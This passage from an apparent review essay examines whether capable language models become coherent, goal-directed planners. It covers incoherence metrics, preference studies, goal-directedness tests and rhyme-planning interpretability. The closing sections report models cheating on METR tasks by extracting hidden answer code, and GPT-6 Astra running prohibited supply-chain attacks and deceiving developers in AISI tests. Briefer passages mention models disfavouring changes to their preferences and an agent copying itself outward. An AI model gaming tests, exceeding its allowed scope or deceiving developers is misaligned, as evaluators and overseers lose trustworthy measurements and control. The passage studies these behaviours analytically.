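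Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot because it collected the subjective judgements of a small group with similar backgrounds. The judges largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. He reports that the trend was larger than the error bars, but averaging can't remove a mistake that all the judges share. For example, he suggests that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones but look more confused because people understand fewer of their actions. *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment* calls his arguments reasonable but too weak to give his conclusions much support.

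A creature that does more things has more chances for those things to conflict. A reader commenting on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong critique of later work, observed that an infant has perhaps five possible actions, which mostly get it fed when it is hungry and asleep when it is tired. Five activities make 10 pairs. If each pair has a 1 percent chance of conflicting, the infant has only about a 10 percent chance of any conflict. An adult with 100 activities has 4,950 pairs and, at the same rate, should expect about 50 conflicts. She is just as good as the infant at fitting any two activities together, but a judge who notices the conflicts will call her less coherent.

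Another reader thought the survey's question combined at least two ideas, how simple an agent's aims are and whether the agent undermines them. A thermostat has one simple aim, so it looks more coherent than Google to a judge who is thinking about a single utility function. But an agent with many complicated aims may still pursue all of them without undermining itself. The reader contrasted such an agent with someone who keeps making and abandoning the same sort of commitment and never learns from it. A judge thinking about simple aims would rate both as less coherent, although only the second is defeating their own purposes.

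Coherence is also a poor guide to how much influence an agent has. Google was probably more coherent when it had fewer than ten employees, but it was far less powerful. The reader who described the infant also argued that a young civilization of orcas would be much safer living next to a nematode worm than next to humans, even if the worm is more coherent. Sohl-Dickstein allows for this possibility, suggesting that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. By that measure, an agent with a capability of 100 that applies only 40 percent of it coherently has an effectiveness of 40, compared with 9 for an agent with a capability of 10 that applies 90 percent.

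### Measuring incoherence by repeating a task

Sohl-Dickstein wanted to replace opinions about coherence with objective measurements, and he later helped develop one. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote after moving to Anthropic, gave language models the same tasks many times and examined whether they made the same mistakes each time.

Their method divides a model's error into two parts. Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one. Variance is how widely its results scatter around their own average. The total error is the squared bias plus the variance, and incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

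$$\text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

The value is 0 when the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 when its results vary but average out to the right answer.

Suppose two programs each try 100 times to write code that passes the same test. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so the right result is 1. The first program passes 10 times, for an average of 0.1 and a squared bias of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The second passes 99 times.

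| Passes in 100 tries | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The second program almost never fails, yet its incoherence is close to the maximum. On a single pass-or-fail test, incoherence is in fact always equal to the pass rate. If a program passes a fraction *p* of the time, where *p* is less than 1, then

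$$\frac{p(1-p)}{(1-p)^2+p(1-p)}=p$$

To measure incoherence over many tests, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. Incoherence can then rise or fall as a model improves. A model that passes each of ten tests half the time has an incoherence of 0.5. If a better model always passes nine of the tests and always fails the tenth, its incoherence is 0. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment how incoherence changes as models improve.

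Hägele and colleagues compare failures caused by bias to the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. But bias often has nothing to do with goals. A model that has learned a false fact about chemistry may give the same wrong answer every time. A model that always answers correctly will also look biased if the answer key contains a mistake, though the researchers assume it has none.

### Longer reasoning and harder questions

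In the summer of 2025, the researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Developers have since released much more capable models. The tasks included difficult multiple-choice science questions, general-knowledge questions, and real software problems to fix. The models also answered questions about safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. In most cases, each model attempted each task at least 30 times.

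Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. Incoherence rose with the length of reasoning for every model and set of tasks they measured this way, and with the number of actions on the software problems. Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers to one question about disconnection on almost every attempt, but they had picked that question because its answers were among the most variable.

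Difficulty might explain the result, since questions that need more reasoning also tend to be harder. One reader of the LessWrong critique thought it was obvious, because models make more mistakes on complex tasks and have no reason to become more consistently misaligned on them. That overstates the case, since a trick question may fool a model the same way every time.

The researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent, although both groups were about equally accurate. Question difficulty can't explain this, since both groups answered the same questions. But the comparison doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the incoherence, because a model that happens to become confused may reason for longer as a result.

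Another experiment favours this interpretation. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger budget for reasoning, accuracy improved, and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning caused incoherence, a larger budget should have increased it. The researchers suspect that a larger budget helps models go back and correct their mistakes, though they could not see how the companies implement these budgets.

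Averaging over several answers reduced incoherence much more. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. If a model's squared bias is 0.1 and its variance is 0.3, its incoherence is 75 percent. Averaging four answers reduces the variance to 0.075 and the incoherence to 43 percent. Averaging is harder for an agent that acts in the world, because some actions, such as deleting a customer's files, can't be undone.

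### Larger models

Larger models made fewer errors overall, but the effect of size on incoherence depended on question difficulty. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones. They tended to be more incoherent on the hardest questions, though Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. As the models grew, bias fell at a similar rate for easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly for hard ones. Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did.

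The researchers repeated the analysis with Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. On the hardest general-knowledge questions, incoherence rose with size for Gemma but not for Llama. The LessWrong critique points out that Gemma's incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the fifth. It accuses the paper of selective emphasis because the abstract highlights the settings in which larger models were more incoherent. According to the critique, coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments.

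The critique seems right about the emphasis. The evidence is too mixed to establish that larger language models are generally more incoherent, even by this definition, but it does count against the view that size alone will reliably make a model's errors more consistent.

### Models trained to imitate an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to copy a program that finds the lowest point of a four-dimensional mathematical valley, which was much steeper in some directions than in others. At each step, the program moved a fixed distance downhill. The models learned from 20,000 recorded paths to predict the program's next step from its current position. They ranged from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, so even the largest was tiny compared with a commercial language model.

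Each model then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. The larger models finished with less error, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. For example, a hypothetical small model might have a squared bias of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5, while a large one might have 0.01 and 0.09. The large model's total error is a tenth as big, but its incoherence is 90 percent instead of 50.

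The researchers conclude that larger models learn the right objective faster than they learn to carry out long sequences of actions consistently. The LessWrong critic objected that the smaller models were biased because they lacked skill, not because they had a different goal. That seems right, since a model that stalls halfway down a valley isn't heading for a different one. A defender of the paper thought the experiment was still evidence that models learn the right target first, though he wasn't sure how strong. The evidence can't be very strong, because the models had only one valley to learn and no competing goal.

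In this experiment, a model always followed the same path from the same starting point, so the variance came from starting in different places. The larger models ended up closer to the bottom of the valley on the whole, so in Soares's behaviourist sense they wanted to reach it more than the smaller ones did. Their incoherence rose only because their bias fell proportionally more than their variance.

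### The dispute over the paper

Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. Their reasons are partly theoretical. Each word or action a language model produces affects what it does next, and only a vanishingly small share of all systems that change step by step in this way optimize a fixed goal.

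The critique answers this by quoting Claude Opus 4.5's observation that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare. Language models can write it because developers trained them to. AI companies are now also working hard to build systems that can reliably solve very difficult problems over long periods, so the rarity of such systems is little evidence of whether the companies will succeed.

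The critic objected mainly to the word "incoherence". By the paper's definition, a rock would be perfectly coherent, and a model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth would be almost completely incoherent, because nearly all of its error would come from variance. The critic asked why this should reassure anyone that the model won't pursue goals against their interests.

One author replied that the word had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. Coherence could also mean making few errors, or making errors that fit together within a single attempt, and the study had measured neither. The author agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence, and promised revisions. *The Hot Mess of AI* refers to "incoherence" in its conference abstract and "error-incoherence"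 in its revised version. Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and this measure as inconsistent in their revised blog post. But the revised abstract still suggests that future AI systems will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

The difference between incoherence across attempts and incoherence within a single attempt matters for safety. An agent might try to copy itself to an outside computer in only one run out of 100, but in that run work skilfully for a week and overcome every obstacle. If the right result is not to try, the agent has an incoherence of 0.99, the same as the program that passed its test 99 times. Its behaviour in the one bad run would still be what people worried about power-seeking have in mind.

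The paper's defender argued that its results were nevertheless relevant to Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky expects an AI system's skills to carry over to new situations better than its good intentions do. A system with excellent skills and a wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time, because it would pursue that goal competently. If it picked a new goal at random every day, it would keep undoing its own work. Failures that follow no pattern are therefore some evidence against Yudkowsky's view. The critic replied that a system hiding its goals could look friendly but incoherent during testing. The defender thought the evidence could fairly be called "extremely weak", but he was glad someone had found a way to study the question.

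Hägele and colleagues also describe one way very capable systems could fail consistently. As capability grows, they expect scatter to disappear, along with any difference between what a system does on average and what its training rewarded. Only the difference between what developers rewarded and what they meant to reward would remain. Suppose a company rewards an agent for closing customer complaints, and a very capable agent learns to close them without solving anything. Its error would then be almost entirely bias. The researchers don't think their own tasks had this problem to any meaningful extent, so their experiments can't show how large it might become, and they recommend more research on it.

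### Why models lose their way

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a response on LessWrong, argues that the same measure covers three problems. A model may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier. It may fail to look for information that would have revealed a danger. Or it may have all the information and still make a bad choice because its values are wrong for that situation.

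The response proposes a way to tell these apart. Researchers would rerun cases in which a model failed, repeating the relevant instruction just before the decision. If the model then behaved well, it had probably lost track of the instruction. In the remaining cases, they would explicitly invite it to ask for more information. Failures that persisted after both changes would suggest that the model's values were the cause. The response predicts that most failures will come from losing track of instructions, especially in long tasks, but it reports no results.

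If that prediction is correct, incoherence on long tasks may not last, because developers have good reason to give models better memory. Better memory would help a model keep to its instructions for longer, but it would also help the model keep to a bad plan.

### Incoherence and the three claims

The survey and the experiments bear mainly on the ability claim. Hägele and colleagues point out that variance usually builds up over successive actions unless something corrects it. The experiments suggest that 2025 models often didn't correct it well, at least when they failed. Soares's argument is about the long tasks that models complete, and the experiments provide little evidence about how models behave in those.

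The measure can't test the reliance claim, because it records a model's results and not how the model reached them. A rat that presses a lever purely from habit may show no variance, while a planner may have good reasons to vary its behaviour. One reader of the critique noted that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always chooses rock is perfectly consistent, but she will lose every time to an opponent who notices.

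It also can't test the exclusivity claim. If a task gave full marks only for deceiving a customer, a model with a firm rule against lying would fail every time. So would a model secretly working for a competitor, and both would have an incoherence of 0.

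## Preferences, goal pursuit and planning in language models of different sizes

A language model whose answers to hard questions vary may still have settled preferences. Some researchers have looked for them by having models make thousands of choices between pairs of events. Others have measured how much of its ability a model uses on a task, or altered a model's internal activity to test whether it was planning for a word it had not yet written. These studies compare weaker models with stronger ones, so they come fairly close to testing the ability and reliance claims directly.

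### Forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of events, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 models of very different sizes, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which of two events they would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and counted how often each model chose each event.

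The researchers then looked for a set of utilities that would explain each model's choices. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different tries, they gave each event an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², which measures how much the utility fluctuates. The probability that the model prefers event *x* to event *y* is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

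Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If $500 has an average utility of 2, a kayak has 1, and both have a variance of 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the model is expected to choose the money 84 percent of the time. If utilities fitted to some of the choices also predict the rest, the choices nearly fit a single ranking.

The predictions were more accurate for models that did better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The strongest models were also undecided less often and had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The three comparisons can come out in eight ways, two of which are circular, so a model that answered at random would produce a circle 25 percent of the time. The largest models did so less than 1 percent of the time. They also came closer to valuing a gamble, such as a 50 percent chance of $100, at the average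 utility of its possible results.

This is evidence that coherence rises with capability, at least in answers to such questions. It doesn't conflict with the mixed results of Hägele and colleagues, because they measured something different, which was how much a model's errors varied on tasks with right answers. But the 23 models differed in maker and training as well as size, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered.

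### Rewording and reordering

A model's preferences would mean little if they depended on how the question was phrased, so Mazeika and colleagues varied the questions they gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the wording, and replaced "A" and "B" with other labels. They also placed some questions after long records of software work. The utilities fitted to the models' answers stayed much the same.

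These checks make it unlikely that those two models' preferences came from one particular wording. They don't show that preferences become more stable as models grow, because showing this would require running the same checks on much weaker models.

The order of the options mattered more. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car in both. They conclude that models express indifference by always answering "A" or always answering "B". Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 preference, which made the fitted utilities more accurate for a wide range of models.

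That explanation is convincing for GPT-4o in this example, because its choice changed sensibly with the amount of money. It is less convincing for a weak model that answers "A" to nearly everything. Averaging would make that model look indifferent between most events, even though it may not have understood the questions.

The example also doesn't rule out the preferential gaps that Thornley described. Adding a few dollars to the $3,000 would help distinguish a gap from indifference, but the sums in the example are too far apart to do this.

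### Firmer preferences or fewer mistakes

Larger models might have fewer circular preferences simply because they make fewer mistakes. Suppose that every model has the same firm ranking of events, but has a probability *e* of giving the wrong answer to any one comparison. For three events, the probability of a circle is

$$e(1-e)^2+e^2(1-e)=e(1-e)$$

The first term is the chance that only the comparison between the best and worst events goes wrong, and the second is the chance that only the other two comparisons go wrong. A model that gets 20 percent of comparisons wrong will produce a circle 16 percent of the time, and one that gets 1 percent wrong will do so about 1 percent of the time. The second model looks much more coherent, although both value the same things. Careless answers cause the same problem in studies of people.

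Mazeika and colleagues think their results show that value systems emerge as models grow. They trained simple programs to read utilities from the models' internal activity, and these programs worked better on larger models. This is some evidence that larger models have a stable ranking of events, but a model that understands the events better should also represent them more clearly, which could also explain the result.

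A model's stated preferences may also have little influence on what it does. The researchers tested this by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time, so the utilities do predict answers to other questions. But the test still measured answers rather than actions, and a substantial minority of the answers didn't match.

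The fitted utilities can conflict with what a model says directly. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life, but it may deny valuing people by nationality if asked. Neither the utilities nor the denial would show how GPT-4o would allocate a hospital's budget.

More capable models also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train large models on much of the same text. That is a simpler explanation than the one suggested by Yudkowsky's remark that very clever people follow the same reasoning whatever their sex. Training can also change a model's preferences without changing its size. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and report that this reduced its political bias, including in new situations.

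Larger models gave lower ratings to events in which an AI gained power by coercion, while their ratings of other kinds of power showed no trend. This is evidence against the exclusivity claim because coercion can be useful for many goals, but it is weak evidence because developers also train models to disapprove of coercion. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences, especially strong ones, had been reversed. Instrumental convergence would lead us to expect this, since a system whose goals change will probably stop pursuing its old ones, but Mazeika and colleagues say the result doesn't show that present models resist such changes.

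### Means and ends

The same researchers tested whether models value some things because of what they lead to. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting points and two endings. Suppose hard work brings a promotion 70 percent of the time and coasting does 20 percent of the time. If a promotion is worth 10 and staying in the same job is worth 0, hard work should be worth 7 and coasting 2. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern more closely. The fit was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic odds, such as hard work making promotion less likely.

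This supports the ability claim, because the larger models' preferences reflected what usually leads to what. It is weaker evidence for the reliance claim, since a model might rate hard work highly because it has read a lot of praise for it, much as the habitual rat has a high stored value for pressing the lever.

An outcome-revaluation test could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could tell the model that anyone who accepts the promotion will have to dismiss her closest friends, and then ask it to choose, purely for the sake of the career, between working hard and coasting. Its preference for hard work should then weaken only if it is planning. The researchers would need to use an unusual drawback, since the model may have learned what to say about common ones.

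Passing this test would still not prove that the model had worked through the steps. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review of research on animals, people and machines, describes the successor representation, a method between planning and habit. An agent using it stores a forecast of where each action tends to lead, separately from how much it values those outcomes. If the value of a promotion changed, the agent could multiply the new value by a stored 70 percent chance that hard work leads to promotion, without thinking about the steps in between. The review points out that early revaluation experiments changed only the reward, so this method could explain their results as well as planning could.

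We could distinguish a planner from an agent with a stored forecast by changing a later step. Suppose hard work leads to a good review, which leads to promotion. If the firm stops promoting people with good reviews, a planner can work out that hard work no longer helps. An agent with a stored forecast would still expect a 70 percent chance of promotion until it updated the forecast through experience or in some other way.

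### How hard models try

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, by Tom Everitt and colleagues, tests what models do with a goal that someone else gives them. Its measure compares a model's actual result with the result it could get by using its abilities fully:

$$\text{goal-directedness}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{potential}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

*R* is the average result. A model that does no better than random choice scores 0, and one that fully uses its abilities scores 1.

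One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two simulated blocks. The model isn't given the blocks' heights, but it can measure each block any number of times. Each measurement is typically off by about 10 percent, so averaging several gives a better estimate.

To estimate a model's potential, the researchers first ask it only to find the height of one block, and they record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of this size and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. They run the simulation 10,000 times to get the average height of the tower that the model should be able to build.

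Suppose there are three blocks, 9, 8 and 7 centimetres high. The possible two-block towers are 17, 16 and 15 centimetres, so a random choice gives 16 on average. When tested on measuring alone, one model is accurate enough that it should always find the 17-centimetre tower. In the full task it measures hastily, building that tower 80 percent of the time and the 16-centimetre one otherwise, for an average of 16.8. A second model measures less accurately and also averages 16.8, which is the most its ability allows.

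| | Actual | Potential | Random | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled model that hurries | 16.8 cm | 17 cm | 16 cm | 0.8 |
| Less skilled model that does its best | 16.8 cm | 16.8 cm | 16 cm | 1.0 |

The two models build equally good towers, but only the second is fully goal-directed.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them again. It then built towers without doing so, and they were not the best available.

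The researchers found no strong relationship between a model's abilities and its goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two of the newest models, came closest to full goal-directedness. But GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o did no better than the others when they had to both choose and build an arrangement, although they were nearly perfect at building one that someone else had chosen. The models differed in both size and training, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. The researchers also didn't test reasoning models systematically, because those models often invented the simulator's replies.

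Long conversations might have confused the models. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so the length of the conversation doesn't fully explain the gap.

Prompting made a modest difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it stayed well below its potential. The models ranked in a fairly consistent order across tasks, including one in which a tower of blocks fell down and the model could rebuild it or give up.

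The measure assumes that models use their full ability on the subtasks. If a model also takes shortcuts when it has only one block to measure, the researchers will underestimate its ability and give it too high a score. Developers often train models to finish quickly and keep their answers short, so a model that measures each block only once may score low because it was trained to trade accuracy for speed. Repeated measuring isn't always evidence of goal pursuit, since some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the same action.

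These results count against a simple version of the reliance claim, in which a model that is better at the parts of a task automatically uses its abilities more fully to complete the whole. They are weaker evidence about planning, because good habits can also lead a model to measure carefully. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that irrelevant cues resembling goals affected the agent it examined. The agent performed well when the researchers changed its surroundings without making the task harder, and when it had to reach an intermediate goal first.

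### A rhyme chosen in advance

Language models write one token at a time, so a model could write most of a line of verse before choosing a rhyme. Anthropic's researchers studied whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, does this, and reported the results in March 2025. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

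Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a second network to break the model's internal activity into features, each of which responds to something recognizable, such as a word or a sound. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) recount in *What's the plan?* that features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When Lindsey's team suppressed these features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". This line differs from the original starting at the fourth word, so the planned rhyme had influenced the words leading up to it.

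The researchers could also make the model end the line with "green", which didn't rhyme, by inserting a feature for that word. According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, when they suppressed the feature for words that rhyme with "it", the line ended with "jaguar".

These results are striking, but Maar and colleagues point out that they come from a few examples in one model, whose internals outside researchers can't examine.

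### What a successful intervention proves

A simple program can sometimes read a future word from a model's internal activity, but this doesn't prove that the model planned the word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Anyone could predict its later numbers, though it never plans them. A model may also contain information that it doesn't use.

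Researchers therefore change the activity and watch what happens. If they suppress a feature and the model's answers get worse, the model was using that feature. If they strengthen or insert one and the answer changes, the feature can control the answer, but the model may not normally rely on it. They also need a comparison, such as suppressing random features, because any large disturbance might change the answer.

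The point in the text where researchers intervene also matters. In one experiment, a model had to complete a couplet that began "She felt a sudden sense of fright". Researchers copied in the internal activity from another run, in which the line ended in "fear", and the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear". Because they made the change at the rhyme word, it may only have altered the model's record of the word it had to rhyme with, and the model could still have picked "appear" when it reached the end of the second line.

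The "rabbit" features met both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning. The first, forward planning, is that the model has an internal representation that causes it to write a particular word later. The second, backward planning, is that this representation also shapes the words in between so that the later word fits.

Even this doesn't meet the four requirements on Arbital. It shows that the model prepared for a word, but not that it predicted the results of several options and ranked them. A waiter who always brings a steak knife to someone who orders steak is also preparing for a later event, but he may do it purely from habit.

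### Does internal planning grow with size?

Hanna and Ameisen compared five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. They gave each model unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". A model can choose correctly between "a" and "an" only if something about the coming noun affects the choice.

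The two smallest models always chose "a". Performance then improved with size, and the largest got more than 80 percent of the "an" cases right. The models chose "an" less often when the researchers suppressed the features for the planned noun, and much more often when they made those features five times as strong in cases the models had got wrong. The medium-sized models therefore had some of the necessary mechanism, but it wasn't always active.

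Ignorance can't explain all of these failures. In a similar test, models had to work out how many dogs were left after four out of five had gone. Those with fewer than 14 billion parameters could find the answer but didn't do so before choosing the verb, so they wrote "there are 1 dog".

Rhyming couplets were harder, and the 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60 percent of them with an exact rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen altered the features for the rhyme's sound at the end of the first line, the larger models often switched to the new rhyme, so they were planning forward. But the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't make it easier to reach. The models mostly started the second line without preparing for its ending, then drew on the first line when they were nearly finished. Hanna and Ameisen did find signs of planning over short phrases, such as "in the night".

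Maar and colleagues found planning in smaller models. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To change a rhyme from "sick" to "pain", they subtracted the model's average activity on lines rhyming with "sick" from its average on lines rhyming with "pain", then added the difference at a single point near the end of the first line. In one case, after they steered Google's Gemma 2 9B toward a different rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" instead of "Soaring above where true joy will sing".

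They tested for backward planning by removing the first line and the last word of the second, then asking the model to complete the second line. If the model had prepared for its rhyme, the remaining words should suggest it, as "bathed in a golden" suggests "light". Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, and larger models generally scored higher.

The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Maar and colleagues' test can detect preparation that covers only the last few words of a line. In Gemma 2 9B, they found two components that carry information about the rhyme into the second line, but these usually affected word choice only near the end of that line. This resembles the short-phrase planning in the largest Qwen-3 models. Neither study shows small models composing a whole line around its last word.

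*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model can have information without using it. The study covered 14 models from three families. In each family, the larger the model, the more easily a simple program could read the coming rhyme from the model's activity at the line break. The researchers then replaced the model's activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme, and counted how often the model switched to that rhyme. The table shows the results for four of the larger models when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer at once, at either the rhyme word or the line break.

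| Model | Switched after a change at the rhyme word | Switched after a change at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B made much use of the information at the line break. The other models kept using the rhyme word. Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

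Size alone can't explain this, so something else about the models' design or training must matter. The Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma 3 27B but hardly uses the information at the line break. Gemma 2 9B is smaller than Gemma 3 12B, yet Maar and colleagues could change its rhymes by intervening there.

Maar and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on training. They compared most of their models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The tuned versions generally showed stronger signs of planning than untuned versions of the same size. They also rhymed better, so tuning may have improved both abilities together.

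This research supports the ability claim, within narrow limits. Larger models more often prepare for a coming word, but usually only a few words ahead and for grammar or rhyme. The research also gives some support to the reliance claim, because the larger Qwen-3 models used their planning features more consistently. But most of the models that Ma and Rui tested, including the largest, contained information about the coming rhyme at the line break and did not rely on it there.

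Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard for a model to learn, so it appears only after training has exhausted simpler ways to improve predictions. Ordinary training on text may also do little to encourage planning. If the model would have written "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, and the model predicts the next word from the correct text. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, so Hanna and Ameisen think it may encourage planning more. Testing this would require comparing models of the same size trained in each way, which their experiments did not do.

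## How AI agents behaved on long tasks in 2025 and 2026

In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published three very different estimates of how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The model had cheated on some of the tasks, and each estimate treated the cheating differently. Soares had predicted that systems good at long tasks would be good at getting past obstacles, and Sol's cheating appears to be an example, with the rules of the test as one of the obstacles.

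### Measuring long tasks when the model cheats

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR estimates the horizon by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though it may need only ten minutes for each. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against confusing the horizon with how long the model can keep running.

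METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task disallows. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
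| As failure (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The estimates differ so much because they treat cheating differently. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, completes three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure and 80 percent if it counts as success. Excluding the five cheating attempts gives 60 percent, but discards half the data. For Sol, excluding them left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of its three estimates for Sol as a robust measurement.

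Even the lowest figure is about four times the 2 hours 42 minutes that METR estimated for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model. So OpenAI's models probably got better at long tasks, and the better model cheated a lot. But the measure makes it hard to tell how ability and cheating are related. A model that cheats may be unable to do the task honestly, or may never have tried, and under the usual method every successful cheat shortens its measured time horizon. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat.

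### Three OpenAI models in one simulation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, defines cheating more broadly, as any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action a model takes to achieve the task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that every model AISI tested had tried to cheat on at least some of the institute's cybersecurity tests, and that Sol had tried to in 12.6 percent of them.

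In September, AISI published a comparison of how often three successive OpenAI models completed a supply-chain attack in a simulated hacking exercise. A supply-chain attack means tampering with software that other people rely on. The exercise did not call for this, and the software was outside its scope. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2 percent (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026).

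AISI had switched off the classifiers, the separate filters that normally block this sort of activity. No live system was at risk, because the test software only simulated the results of each command. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that Astra began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, so AISI was testing what the model does when the permitted methods don't seem to work. AISI considers the main weakness of its results to be that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

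Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that the zero for GPT-5.5 comes from a smaller set of tests, which makes it less certain. If GPT-5.5 completed attacks as often as Sol, 30 runs would still include no completed attacks about 14 percent of the time.

The gap between Sol and Astra could also come partly from skill, since completing an attack takes ability as well as willingness. Suppose each model tried in 40 percent of its runs. If Sol succeeded in 16 percent of those attempts and Astra in 73 percent, they would complete attacks in about 6 and 29 percent of all runs, despite being equally willing. AISI also found that Astra carried out other unsanctioned activities, such as inventing identities to deceive developers, more often than the older models. That makes it less likely that skill at the final steps explains the whole gap, although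 these activities take some skill too.

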